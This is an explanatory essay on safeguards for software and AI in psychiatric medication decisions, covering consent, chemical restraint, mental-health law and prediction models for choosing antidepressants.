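# Safeguards for AI involvement in psychiatric medication decisions

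## How psychiatric drugs are prescribed and where software enters

Psychotropic drugs, which clinicians prescribe to change mood, thought, perception or behaviour, are very widely used. Moncrieff, Hobday and colleagues (2025) report in *Evidence on antidepressant withdrawal* that almost a fifth of people in the United Kingdom and the United States take an antidepressant each year, and that half of the British users have done so for more than a year.

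Software is now used in many decisions about these drugs. Some programs warn a doctor about a risky combination, and others estimate which antidepressant is likely to help. Patients ask chatbots about their doses. In Utah, a state agreement allows one company's system to renew certain psychiatric prescriptions. Safeguards for these uses have to address both whether the drug suits the patient and whether the patient, or someone entitled to speak for the patient, had a real say in taking it.

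### The main classes of drug

| Class | A common use | A serious risk |
|---|---|---|
| Antidepressants | Depression | Increased suicidal thoughts or behaviour in some people under 25, especially in the first weeks or after a dose change |
| Antipsychotics | Psychosis, a loss of contact with reality | Tardive dyskinesia, uncontrollable muscle movements that can follow long use of the older drugs |
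| Mood stabilisers | Bipolar disorder | Poisoning if lithium builds up in the blood, which is why patients need regular tests |
| Benzodiazepines | Short-term anxiety | Dependence after long use |
| Stimulants | Attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) | Raised blood pressure and heart rate |

Drug class names are a loose guide to what the drugs treat. *Mental Health Medications*, an overview by the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), notes that doctors also prescribe antidepressants for anxiety, pain and insomnia, and use some epilepsy drugs as mood stabilisers. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) allows for this in its guidance for care home inspectors, which counts as psychotropic any drug that affects brain activity associated with mental processes and behaviour. Valproic acid, an epilepsy drug, falls under the rules for psychotropic drugs when a home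 uses it to treat a mental disorder in a resident with no history of seizures or migraine. An audit that searched only for drugs labelled "antipsychotic" would miss valproic acid used as a substitute.

### From diagnosis to stopping

A medication decision is a series of decisions. The clinician diagnoses a condition, decides whether to start a drug, chooses one, sets the dose, monitors the effects, renews the prescription and, at some point, considers stopping it.

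A psychiatric diagnosis does not settle whether a drug is the right treatment, and NIMH warns that a patient may need to try several drugs before finding one that works with tolerable side effects. Monitoring varies by drug. Patients taking lithium need checks of their lithium blood level, kidneys and thyroid, while those taking newer antipsychotics need checks of their weight, glucose and lipids.

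Renewing a prescription, which means supplying more of the same drug at the same dose, is a decision to continue treatment, though it looks like the most clerical step. For people on maintenance treatment, who keep taking a drug to prevent symptoms from returning, the American Psychiatric Association's *Psychiatric Medications* describes regular visits at which the doctor checks that the drug still works, that side effects are not causing problems and that the patient is doing well. A renewal without those checks continues the drug by default, and drugs continued this way can accumulate. Mirhom (2026), in *Deprescribing in Psychiatry*, describes patients on five to seven psychiatric drugs, often because a different clinician added one at each visit or because each new symptom brought a new prescription.

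Stopping a psychiatric drug gets less attention than starting one, though Oyedeji (2026), in *Discontinuing Antidepressants in MDD*, calls stopping "as much a clinical act" as starting. Deprescribing is the planned reduction or stopping of a drug whose harms may outweigh its benefits. It has recently become a political aim too. In May, HHS (2026) announced an action plan against psychiatric overprescribing that promotes deprescribing "when clinically indicated", along with informed consent and shared decision-making.

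### Four kinds of software

Software that issues fixed-rule alerts is the oldest kind in routine use. When a prescriber chooses a drug or dose, it checks the order against a list of conditions and interrupts if one is met. Simona, Lourenço and colleagues (2026), in *QT prolongation alerts lead to monitoring but rarely to therapeutic changes*, studied a system at Geneva University Hospitals that warns about QT prolongation, a delay in the heart's electrical recovery that can in rare cases cause a fatal rhythm. Its database gives each of about 1,800 substances a score from 0 to 3. The software adds up the scores of everything on the patient's prescription and, if the total is 4 or more, shows a warning with two buttons, "continue" and "cancel". The antipsychotic haloperidol scores 2 and the heart drug amiodarone scores 3, so prescribing them together triggers a warning.

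The prescriber makes the final decision and can override a warning. In Geneva, researchers followed 154 patients whose prescribers had done so. Most had a heart tracing within a week, but doctors changed the medication of only three (2%). That figure excludes prescriptions that doctors cancelled when they saw the warning, so it understates the system's effect by an unknown amount. The rule was also crude. In 72 of the 154 cases, the total reached 4 only because the software counted as-needed drugs, many of which the patient had not taken in the previous day.

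Doctors elsewhere also override most alerts. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review, traces "alert fatigue" to the all-or-nothing design of early systems, in which most warnings were clinically irrelevant to the patient. Because an overridden alert may have been irrelevant, the override is weak evidence that the doctor made a mistake.

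Prediction models also bear mainly on the choosing step. These statistical or machine-learning models use the records of many earlier patients to estimate the chance of an outcome for one patient. *Psychiatry in the age of AI* describes the typical case, in which a model uses a patient's genetics, sleep measurements and past responses to estimate the probability that a particular antidepressant or antipsychotic will work. If the probability is low, the physician, who keeps the final decision, can change the plan before the patient spends weeks on an ineffective drug. However, in *Machine learning approaches in the therapeutic outcome prediction in major depressive disorder*, Ntam, Huebner and colleagues (2025) consider the usefulness of such systems in clinics insufficiently demonstrated.

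Language models, AI systems trained on text that answer in ordinary language, can be used at any step of prescribing because users can ask them anything. Most of what researchers know about their prescribing advice comes from tests with invented patients. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, a systematic review, found 14 studies of language models as support for clinical decisions, 13 of which used written cases. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 and has since replaced several times, often picked suitable antidepressants but in many evaluations also included poor or contraindicated ones.

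A clinician who consults a language model decides what to do with its answer. Patients who consult one at home make that decision themselves, possibly without any professional knowing. They cannot prescribe for themselves, but they can skip doses or stop their medication because of the answer. Nadkarni, Faust and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health*, warn that patients may mistake a model's output for professional advice and be unable to judge its accuracy.

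Some products combine these techniques in clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or recommendations. Correll (2026), in *AI and the Future of Psychiatry*, describes a system he is helping to develop, which is meant to use the health record and the consultation to offer the clinician two or three treatment options. If an important fact is missing, such as whether the patient has ever been manic, the system must present questions instead of recommendations, which seems sensible. Correll also reports that in data on 40,000 patients, clinicians whose past choices matched the system's suggestions had better outcomes, but this comparison cannot separate the effect of the choices from differences between the clinicians or their patients.

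The fourth kind of software renews prescriptions itself. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes an agreement under which a system from the company Legion may renew some maintenance drugs but may not start a drug or change a dose. A physician must review the first 250 requests before they reach the pharmacy. After that, the software makes the final decision in cases it does not pass to a clinician, and physicians check its work afterwards.

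For the other three kinds, a human decides, but not necessarily with much thought. Doctors who see too many warnings learn to click past them. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong, is the opposite problem. A safeguard that requires only a clinician's signature is vulnerable to both.

### What sets these decisions apart

Doctors can check whether a blood pressure drug is working with a cuff, but they judge treatment for depression mainly by what the patient reports, usually as a score on a rating scale. Remission means that the score has fallen below a set threshold. A blood test can show a patient's lithium level, but not whether the patient feels better.

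It also takes weeks to tell whether a drug is working. Antidepressants usually take four to eight weeks to work, according to NIMH, and sleep, appetite and energy often improve before mood does. Antipsychotics may need up to six weeks to reach their full effect. A doctor or program assessing a prescription after two weeks may see side effects and little benefit from a drug that will later help.

Stopping a psychiatric drug can also cause withdrawal symptoms, though researchers dispute how often this happens with antidepressants. In *Double counting, double standards*, Baethge, Bschor and Henssler (2025) defend their earlier meta-analysis, in which 31% of patients had symptoms after stopping an antidepressant and 17% had them after stopping a placebo. In randomised trials that compared the two directly, the difference was only 8 percentage points. Moncrieff and colleagues object that most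 of the underlying studies relied on symptoms that patients happened to mention. Using only the five studies that assessed symptoms systematically, they estimate a rate of 55%, with a confidence interval from 31% to 81%, without subtracting the placebo rate.

Studies miss some symptoms when researchers don't ask patients about them, but questionnaires also pick up complaints the drug didn't cause. In one trial, 44% of patients reported symptoms after stopping a placebo. The larger gap in the evidence concerns long-term users. Patients in the original meta-analysis had taken their drug for less than six months on average, and those in four of the five studies that Moncrieff and colleagues kept had taken it for twelve weeks or less. Baethge and colleagues reply that none of three recent meta-analyses found a significant link between length of treatment and withdrawal, but they consider the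 question unsettled.

Withdrawal resembles the illness, which complicates renewals. Its common symptoms include anxiety, fatigue and low mood, and Moncrieff and colleagues argue that researchers and clinicians can mistake them for relapse. A patient who misses a week of tablets, feels dreadful and asks for more may be relapsing or in withdrawal. If the only question on the renewal form is whether the drug helps, the patient will give the same answer in both cases.

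The drug can also affect how the patient judges it. Sedation or confusion may leave someone less able to notice a harm or complain about it. The illness can affect this judgement too, and a person with delusions may reject a drug that would restore clearer thinking. A patient's view at any one moment, on or off the drug, is therefore important but not conclusive evidence.

Some patients cannot easily refuse medication. A care-home resident, for example, depends on the same staff for tablets, meals, washing and company, and may be unable to express an objection.

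### Consent, capacity and chemical restraint

Informed consent is agreement to treatment by a person who has been given the relevant information and is free to refuse. It requires capacity, which is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision. A person may have capacity for some decisions but not others. US federal rules for care homes, in *Requirements for States and Long Term Care Facilities* (eCFR), give residents the right to refuse or discontinue treatment. If a court finds a resident incompetent, a representative exercises the resident's rights but must consider the resident's wishes.

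The HHS guidance adds that before a home starts a psychotropic drug or raises its dose, staff must inform the resident or representative of the benefits, risks and alternatives, and the resident may decline. Carnahan (2025), in *2025 Updates to CMS Surveyor Guidance on Psychotropic Drug Use*, considers most of the guidance a clarification of older rules but thinks this explicit consent requirement is new. The requirement does not apply to renewals at the same dose.

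A chemical restraint is a drug given to control behaviour or for staff convenience, rather than to treat a medical condition. Under the HHS definition, giving an unnecessary drug that subdues a resident so that care takes less effort counts as convenience, whatever the staff intended. A drug that began as treatment becomes a restraint if staff keep giving it after the symptom has gone and it still sedates the resident. CMS, the HHS agency that oversees care homes, made only technical changes to the guidance in *Revisions to State Operations Manual (SOM), Appendix PP* (2025) and left these definitions in place.

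Off-label use means prescribing a drug for a purpose the regulator has not approved. Whether a use is off-label does not determine whether it is restraint. Doctors prescribe beta-blockers off-label for stage fright at the patient's own request, which is not restraint. HHS treats even an approved use as restraint if the drug makes the resident easier to manage and staff should have tried a safer approach without drugs first.

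### Two patients

Suppose a woman of thirty sees her doctor with a first episode of depression. The doctor suggests an antidepressant and explains the alternatives, including psychotherapy. She can read about the drug, ask a chatbot, refuse the prescription, or accept it and not take the tablets. If a prediction model has ranked the wrong drug first, she will probably lose a month or two and have some side effects. That harm is real, but she will notice the failure herself and can go back and tell her doctor.

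Suppose a man of eighty-four with dementia shouts at night in his care home and keeps trying to get out of bed. The night staff ask for something to settle him, and a doctor orders an antipsychotic. These drugs carry a warning about stroke and death in older people with dementia, but he cannot follow an explanation of it. He may be in pain, hungry or frightened by an unfamiliar carer, and HHS expects the home to rule out these causes. According to Carnahan's summary, only danger to himself or others would justify the drug, though serious distress can count as such danger.

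The next morning, staff record that he slept. The drug made their night easier, and they would have written the same thing whether it had relieved his distress or merely subdued him. Software trained on such records could learn to count sedation as success. If the order then renews automatically every month, nobody has to reconsider whether the drug is helping unless a rule forces them to. US rules require a home to attempt gradual dose reductions unless there is a clinical reason not to, and Carnahan doubts that inspectors would accept "resident stable" as such a reason.

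Several kinds of evidence bear on how to protect these two patients. Ethical argument can explain why a refusal deserves respect, but not how often people override one. Randomised trials can show whether a drug or a tool changes outcomes for patients like those who took part. Experiments with written cases can isolate how software's advice affects a clinician, without involving a real patient. Inspections and audits cover ordinary practice but depend heavily on what staff wrote down. Deployed systems and incident reports reveal unexpected failures, usually without a count of the cases that went well. Legal texts set out what providers must do, but checking whether they comply requires one of the other methods.

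## Consent, refusal and the argument for protecting patients' choices

The argument for leaving a medication decision with the patient starts from the fact that the patient has to live with the results, including side effects and any change in mood or clarity of thought. A doctor knows far more about what a drug usually does, but much less about how this patient would weigh a better mood against gaining ten kilos. Under informed consent, the doctor therefore supplies the information and the patient decides.

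A patient's agreement counts as consent only if they knew what they were agreeing to. The doctor must disclose whatever is material, which in US law means whatever would matter to a reasonable patient's decision. For an antidepressant, that plausibly includes the expected benefit, common and serious side effects, the alternatives (including no drug at all) and what may happen on stopping. Even an informed patient's agreement is not enough if she believes her doctor will stop seeing her unless she takes the drug.

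Software can shape which options a patient hears about and in what order. This problem is probably more serious than whether doctors must tell patients that they used software, which is the subject of most of the ethical debate.

### Telling patients about AI

The simplest argument for disclosing the use of AI is that patients care about it. Findley and co-authors argue that information is likely to be material if it would change many patients' decisions, and they expect disclosure of AI use to have that effect. Hatherley (2025), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, rejects this argument and three others for a duty to disclose.

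His main objection, which he takes from the legal scholar Glenn Cohen, is that doctors draw on many things they never mention, such as journal articles, the last thirty patients they saw and "vague memories from a medical school lecture". *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) makes a similar point about software that reads heart tracings and rule-based risk scores, which affect treatment although doctors do not usually discuss them. If it is acceptable not to mention these, defenders of disclosure need to explain why AI is different.

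One reply is that doctors apply their own judgement to a half-remembered lecture, but may see an AI's ranked list before they have formed a view. Automation bias then makes it hard for them to reject the top item. A flawed ranking also repeats its mistake in every clinic that uses it, whereas doctors' memories differ.

Hatherley argues persuasively that disclosure would not resolve this kind of worry. A doctor who relies too heavily on an opaque program is no better able to explain the advice after telling the patient about that reliance. If the program is unreliable, the hospital should not be using it. He fears that developers and hospitals would use disclosure to deflect blame by saying that the patient knew and agreed. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* similarly argues that a patient's consent does not make it acceptable to use tools that a physician has reason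 to believe are faulty.

However, Hatherley's argument covers only decision support, where a clinician still makes the decision. The case for disclosure strengthens as the clinician's role shrinks. In *When and what patients need to know about AI in clinical care*, Shaw, Lorenzini and colleagues think that patients often don't need to be told about AI, but that clinicians must seek specific consent when it makes decisions instead of supporting them. The legal scholar Sara Gerke, in an interview with Medical Economics (2025), proposes that doctors should explain more as AI's influence on treatment grows. She adds that current US consent doctrine does not necessarily require disclosure in most cases, with exceptions such as when a patient asks directly.

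Shaw and colleagues also expect that AI will become routine and that its ordinary use will then need no special mention. Bioethics Today's *AI, Informed Consent, and Fallacious Reasoning* objects that a practice is not justified just because it has become common. That seems right, though familiarity does change what a reasonable patient already assumes.

### What patients say they want

Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi (2026), in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, report a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026. In the survey, 72% said it was "extremely" or "very" important that a doctor or other provider "tells them if they are using AI in their healthcare". For specific tasks, 81% said a provider or their office should tell them if AI is used to make a diagnosis, and 64% said the same about ordering prescription refills from a pharmacy. Asked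 about control, 63% wanted more say over whether providers use AI in their care, and 21% were comfortable with the say they had.

In a November 2025 survey reported in the University of Michigan's *AI in Healthcare*, 54% of US adults wanted providers to ask permission each time they used AI for clinical purposes such as choosing treatments or diagnosing patients. Another 32% wanted only to be notified, and 14% wanted neither. The polling firm sampled 3,000 adults but gave each of them one of three sets of questions, so these results probably come from about 1,000 people.

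Surveys elsewhere found similar results, though with weaker samples. Digital Health's *Patients call for transparency around the use of AI in healthcare* reports that 71% of 243 respondents to a survey by the Patients Association, a UK charity, said it was very important that patients be told when AI is involved in their care. This does not seem to reflect hostility to the technology. The European Patients' Forum's *AI Survey Report 2026* (2026) reports that 98% of respondents thought AI could contribute positively to healthcare, in a survey with 874 responses from patients and their representatives.

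None of these questions mentioned psychiatric drugs. The Pew item on refills was about ordering them from a pharmacy, which many people would take to be clerical, so the 64% figure is a poor guide to what they would think of software that decides whether an antidepressant should continue. Respondents could also say they wanted to be told without giving anything up. Findley's test requires that patients change their decisions, and none of these surveys measured whether they would.

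Hatherley doubts that even such a measurement would settle the matter, because in a homophobic society many patients might change their decision on learning that their doctor was gay, and the doctor would still have no duty to tell them. The surveys therefore support telling patients about a decision-support tool, since most want to know and telling them takes little effort, but they do not show that a doctor who says nothing about it has treated the patient without valid consent.

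### What a right to human review adds

Hatherley examines Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm's argument for a right to refuse diagnosis and treatment planning by AI. The strong version of this right would let patients refuse any AI involvement. Hatherley objects that hospitals would have to run parallel systems once machine learning is built into ordinary equipment such as heart monitors. A weaker version covers only decisions that software makes by itself. Hatherley's objections mostly don't apply to this version, which is the relevant one for software that renews prescriptions.

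Unlike the other protections, a right to human review lets the software decide first. Suppose a program refuses to renew a woman's antidepressant because she reported missing a week of tablets. A human reviewer can listen to an explanation the form had no box for, such as a week in hospital with pneumonia, and overrule the program. The right is worth little if she does not know that software made the decision, so it comes with a duty to tell her. It is also worth little if the reviewer sees only the program's conclusion, has two minutes and lacks the authority to change anything.

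Offering human review only on request gives the least protection to patients who cannot ask for it, such as a care-home resident with dementia. These patients need scheduled human reviews, whether or not anyone complains.

### The value judgement inside a ranking

Suppose a program compares two antidepressants for one patient. The numbers here are invented. Drug A brings remission in 40% of similar patients and causes an unpleasant side effect in 30%. Drug B brings remission in 35% and causes the side effect in 10%. To rank them, the program needs a single score, and a simple one is

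score = remission − *w* × side effect

where *w* is the weight given to the side effect.

| *w* | Drug A | Drug B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.350 | A |
| 0.10 | 0.370 | 0.340 | A |
| 0.25 | 0.325 | 0.325 | Tie |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.300 | B |

The ranking of the two drugs reverses at *w* = 0.25. Out of 100 patients, drug A produces five more remissions than drug B and twenty more cases of the side effect, so the choice depends on whether one extra remission is worth four extra cases of the side effect. More data would make the percentages more accurate, but someone would still have to make that judgment. Setting *w* to zero is also a judgment, because it assumes that the side effect does not matter.

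Errors in the predictions change the weight at which the drugs' ranking flips. If the true gap in remission were two percentage points instead of five, the ranking would flip at *w* = 0.10, and if it were eight points, at *w* = 0.40. A patient who strongly dislikes the side effect, with a weight of 0.50, should prefer drug B in all three cases. For a patient with a weight of 0.25, the model cannot determine which drug is better, and a program that displays a confident first choice would mislead her.

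Real systems contain such weights. Hatherley cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which favoured treatments likely to lengthen life over those likely to preserve its quality. He replies that textbooks contain values too, and that a program's values pose a negligible threat so long as the clinician knows what they are and discusses the options properly. But a doctor cannot meet that condition if the list shows drug A at the top without showing the weight that put it there. The patient would benefit far more from learning that the ranking depends on how much she minds the side effect than from learning that her doctor used AI.

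By default, the developer sets the weight *w*, often without describing it as a value judgement. An insurer might prefer a weight that favours cheap drugs, and a doctor may use the one that suits most of their patients. The consent argument supports letting the patient choose, because she will experience the side effect. Asking patients for their preferences is practicable. *Antidepressant Treatment Personalized by Preference, Not Pharmacogenomics* (Psychiatric Times, 2026) describes PETRUSHKA, a tool for choosing antidepressants that takes account of which side effects a patient would rather avoid.

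A patient who has never taken an antidepressant may not know how much she will mind sedation or a loss of sexual interest, and her answer may depend on how the question is worded. Clinicians should also remove dangerous options before weighing her preferences, since no preference about side effects makes a contraindicated drug safe. It would be reasonable to show the patient a default that she can change, both at the start and after a few weeks' experience.

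The care-home case shows what can go wrong if someone other than the patient sets the weight. If the side effect is sedation and the program has learned from staff notes to count it as success, *w* is effectively negative, whether or not anyone intended that. At *w* = −0.10, drug A outscores drug B by 0.43 to 0.36, partly because it sedates more people.

### When the drug changes the patient's preferences

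So far the weight a patient gives to the side effect has stayed fixed, but psychiatric drugs can change what people care about. Suppose a woman gives it a weight of 0.50 before treatment, so drug B suits her better. Her doctor prescribes drug A, which dulls her emotions enough that the side effect no longer bothers her. The weight falls to 0.10, and she now sincerely says that drug A was the right choice. Had she taken drug B, the weight would have stayed at 0.50 and she would have approved of that drug instead. She would be satisfied in either case, so a satisfaction survey couldn't show which drug served her better.

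A patient's preferences before treatment are not a neutral standard, because the illness has shaped them. A severely depressed person may place little value on remission because she cannot imagine it.

Philosophers have asked what makes a preference a person's own. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt appealed to higher-order desires, arguing that a craving is more truly a person's own if they also want to have it. This helps with addiction, but a drug that changes a desire may also change whether the person endorses it. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), John Christman argued that what matters is whether the person would have resisted the process that formed the preference if they had paid attention to it. This test fits medication better. If a woman takes a drug partly because she knows it might make her less anxious about her work, her new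 calm is her own even though the drug produced it.

Peter Kramer's *Listening to Prozac* (1993) describes patients who felt more like themselves on the drug than they ever had off it. Other patients feel flattened, or as if they have been replaced by someone easier to live with. Authenticity therefore does not generally favour the unmedicated state, but it is a reason to ask each patient, more than once, whether they feel like themselves on medication.

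Work on mental integrity explains why a patient's refusal can matter even when treatment would leave them with good preferences. Jan-Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel argue in *Crimes Against Minds* (2014) for a right to mental self-determination. They distinguish influences that work through a person's own reasoning from those that bypass it, as a drug hidden in someone's food obviously does. On this view, the secrecy wrongs the person even if they later feel better and are glad of it. The view needs some limit, though, or it would forbid emergency treatment of a man who is delirious and pulling out his drip.

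Clinicians could look for the patient's settled view at several points. Approval after treatment is the easiest to collect. The psychiatrist Alan Stone defended some compulsory treatment on the ground that patients would later be grateful for it, an argument known as the "thank you" theory. Gratitude from someone who has recovered and can describe what they gained and lost deserves weight. But patients can also approve of a treatment because it has removed their ability to object, and clinicians need other evidence, such as what the patient says on a lower dose, to distinguish the two cases. Approval after treatment also comes too late to authorise the first dose.

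Wishes stated beforehand avoid both problems. In a psychiatric advance directive, a person with capacity records which treatments they would accept or refuse in a later crisis. Someone with bipolar disorder may know from several past episodes which drug left them unable to read. Some directives also ask clinicians to override a refusal that the person expects to make when manic.

The case for advance directives is weaker when people have not experienced the condition they are writing about. Few people who write one about dementia have lived with it, and their priorities may change once they do. Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that the earlier, competent wishes should prevail. Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that clinicians owe more to the patient's present interests. For antipsychotics given to calm agitation, the two positions will often lead to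 the same decision, because the patient refused the drugs in the past and resists them now. The decision is harder when a resident once refused all sedatives but is now terrified every night.

Continuing consent means asking again at intervals and letting the patient stop at any time. It suits drugs whose effects on an individual patient can't be predicted, and it catches changes in circumstances that a directive would miss. But every answer after the first comes from someone already under the drug's influence or in withdrawal from it. Each method fails in different circumstances, so agreement between them is more convincing than any one alone. If a patient's directive, her view at the start and her view after three months all favour the drug, there is little cause for concern. If they conflict, a person should look into why, and software should not renew the prescription in the meantime.

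### The law on treatment without consent

In the United States, two Supreme Court decisions set the constitutional limits for prisoners and criminal defendants. Walter Harper, a prisoner in Washington State, had accepted antipsychotics for years before refusing them in November 1982. The state medicated him against his will for about a year under a written policy. In *Washington v. Harper* (1990), the justices agreed that he had a "significant liberty interest" in avoiding unwanted antipsychotics and noted that the drugs aim to change a patient's cognitive processes. But they held that a state may medicate a seriously mentally ill prisoner who refuses if he endangers himself or others and the drugs serve his medical interest.

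Harper argued that the state must first find him incompetent and then determine what he would have chosen if competent, a standard known as substituted judgement. The court rejected this standard because it ignored the state's interest in reducing danger. The court also held that he had no right to have a judge decide, and that a committee of a psychiatrist, a psychologist and a prison official was enough, provided that none of them was currently treating him.

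The procedure was still fairly demanding, and it is a useful example of what "human review" can mean. Harper was entitled to 24 hours' notice, during which he could not be medicated, and to the reasons for the proposed treatment. He was also entitled to a hearing at which he could question staff, and to an independent adviser who understood the psychiatric issues. A committee had to review the case again after seven days, and the treating psychiatrist then had to report every fourteen days.

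The majority also declined to assume that physicians would prescribe these drugs for reasons unrelated to patients' medical needs. The federal rules for care homes reflect less trust, since they define and forbid drugging for staff convenience.

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Sell v. United States* (2003), the government wanted to medicate a defendant for a different purpose, to make him fit to stand trial. Charles Sell, a former dentist with a long history of delusions, faced charges of fraud and attempted murder. A magistrate had found him dangerous, but two higher courts disagreed, so danger could not justify the drugs. The Christian Science Monitor's *To stand trial, defendants can be medicated by force* lists the four findings that the Supreme Court required: important government interests are at stake, medication will significantly further them and is unlikely to have side effects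 that make the trial unfair, it is necessary to further those interests, and it is medically appropriate. The Supreme Court found that the lower courts had not established all four and set aside the order to medicate him.

Justice Breyer expected such cases to be rare, though critics have since argued that they became routine. Neither decision directly governs a voluntary outpatient or a private care home, but the practice in *Sell* of naming the purpose of medication is useful there too. "He needs it" could mean that the drug treats his illness, protects other people or makes him easier to manage, and each of these requires different evidence.

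Under the Mental Health Act 1983, clinicians in England and Wales can give a detained patient psychiatric medication for three months without consent. After that, they need either the patient's consent or a certificate from an independent doctor. The *Mental Health Act 2025* will cut this period to two months for patients who lack capacity and have made no conflicting decision in advance. If a patient refuses with capacity, or has a valid advance decision ruling out the drug, clinicians will need a "compelling reason" and a second-opinion doctor's certificate from the start, except in defined emergencies.

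The definition of a compelling reason protects patients less than it seems to. A compelling reason exists if there is no appropriate alternative, or if the patient has refused every alternative. A woman who refuses olanzapine but accepts another suitable treatment is therefore protected, while a woman who refuses all treatment is not. The reform protects a choice between treatments much better than it protects a refusal of treatment. It also matters who draws up the list of alternatives. If clinicians came to rely on software for that list, patients would have no chance to accept a drug missing from its formulary.

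The Act also requires the clinician to identify alternatives, help the patient take part and consider the patient's past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values. NHS Providers, which represents NHS trusts, notes that health bodies will have to help people make "advance choice documents" and that clinicians will need a reason for not following one.

Almost none of this applies yet. The Act became law on 18 December 2025, but Hill Dickinson's *Mental Health Act updates in force from 6 April 2026* (2026) says most of it is not in force. The parts that started in February 2026 mainly concern discharge and restricted patients, and those that started in April concern incident reporting and private providers' human rights duties. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental Health Act resources* gives no time-frame for the rest. Bevan Brittan's *The Mental Health Act 2025* says the remaining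 changes depend on a new code of practice, which will probably take more than a year to finalise.

### Supported decision-making and best interests

A more radical challenge comes from Article 12 of the 2006 UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which requires states to recognise that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others and to provide the support they need to exercise it. Legal capacity is the standing to make legally recognised decisions, which is different from the mental ability to make them well. The United Kingdom has ratified the convention, but the United States has only signed it.

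In *General Comment No. 1* (2014), the UN committee that monitors the convention interpreted Article 12 as requiring states to replace substituted decision-making, in which someone else decides, with supported decision-making, in which the person decides with help. If nobody can establish what a person wants even after real effort, the committee says decisions should follow the "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead of the person's best interests. It regards forced psychiatric treatment as a violation of the convention.

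Supporters of protecting patients' choices argue that doctors often find incapacity because a patient disagrees with them, since few question the capacity of a patient who accepts treatment. They also point out that "best interests" leaves room for the interests of whoever is deciding. The history of sedation in care homes gives that argument some force. Many people who fail a capacity test can decide with simpler language, more time or a trusted friend present. A person who cannot weigh up the risk of stroke may still make it clear that the tablets frighten him.

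Critics reply that the committee's rule fails for people who are most ill. *Reversing hard won victories in the name of human rights* (Freeman and colleagues, 2015) argued that banning all involuntary treatment could deny patients the care they need and so undermine other rights, including the right to health. A man in acute psychosis may refuse the drug he asked for in writing when well, so that his will conflicts with his present preference. Support can also turn into pressure, particularly if the supporter is a tired relative or a member of staff. In practice, someone else will decide for a patient who cannot communicate, and calling the decision an interpretation of the patient's will may only make it harder to challenge.

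Legislators have mostly sought a compromise. The 2025 Act leaves the final decision with clinicians but requires them to consider what a patient without capacity would have wanted. The New Zealand Government's *Biggest mental health law change in over 30 years* (2026) announces a law that strengthens supported decision-making and introduces independent advocacy while keeping compulsory care. The law takes effect in two years.

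The critics seem right that some power to override must remain, because an absolute ban would abandon people whose own earlier wishes favour treatment. The committee also seems right that decisions should start with what the person wants, with best interests as a fallback that someone must justify in writing. This would change most decisions about the man of eighty-four who shouts at night. A prediction model trained on other residents could estimate whether an antipsychotic would quieten him, but his daughter may know that he always slept with the light on, which the model's training data would not include.

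## Prediction models and trials of tools for choosing an antidepressant

Only about a third of patients reach remission on their first antidepressant, so software that could reliably rank the drugs for each patient would be valuable. Researchers have tested two tools designed to do this in randomised trials. AID-ME ranks drugs only by the chance of remission, while PETRUSHKA also uses the patient's preferences about side effects.

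### From a questionnaire to a ranking

The AID-ME (Artificial Intelligence in Depression – Medication Enhancement) model comes from the Canadian company Aifred Health. *Development and Validation of a Deep-Learning Model for Differential Treatment Benefit Prediction* (Benrimoh, Armstrong and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. The patient and clinician answer questions on 25 points, including age, sex, race, insomnia, appetite, guilt and suicidal thoughts. The software feeds the answers into a neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers that developers tune until its outputs fit known outcomes.

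The network also takes the drug as an input. For each patient, the software runs the network ten times, changing only the drug, to estimate the probability of remission with each of eight common antidepressants and two combinations. The doctor sees the treatments listed in order of probability, with dosing advice and the five answers that most influenced each prediction. The ranking depends only on remission, so it does not account for side effects.

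The developers trained and tested the network on records of 9,042 adults from 21 depression studies (22 by the model paper's count), which ran between 1991 and 2016. They used 80% of the patients for training and 10% for tuning, and kept the remaining 875 for a final test.

The model's data excluded everyone who had taken a placebo, since no doctor would choose one from the list of treatments. If the screen shows a 45% chance of remission on sertraline, that figure includes people who would have recovered without the drug, and the model cannot estimate how many. The ranking may help a patient choose between drugs, but it cannot help her decide whether to consent to taking one at all.

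### Predicting recovery and choosing between drugs

A model can be good at predicting who will recover and still be useless for choosing a drug. To see why, it helps to split a prediction into three parts:

log-odds of remission = *f*(patient) + *g*(drug) + *h*(patient, drug)

Log-odds express a probability so that separate influences can be added together. Here *f* is the patient's general outlook, *g* is how well the drug works on average, and *h* is how much better or worse than average the drug works for this patient. To compare two drugs for one patient, the software in effect subtracts one prediction from the other, and *f* cancels out. If *h* is always zero, the same drug ranks first for everyone.

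The following invented figures show the difference.

| Patient | Drug A, without *h* | Drug B, without *h* | Drug A, with *h* | Drug B, with *h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recently ill, employed | 60% | 55% | 60% | 55% |
| Ill for years, unemployed | 30% | 26% | 30% | 38% |

Without *h*, the model correctly predicts that the first patient will do much better than the second, but it recommends drug A for both. A doctor could get the same advice from a single sentence in a guideline. The version with *h* recommends a different drug for the second patient.

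The usual accuracy score, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), does not separate these abilities. AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher probability of recovery to a randomly chosen patient who recovered than to one who did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. A model that captures *f* well can have a high AUC even if it contains no information about *h*.

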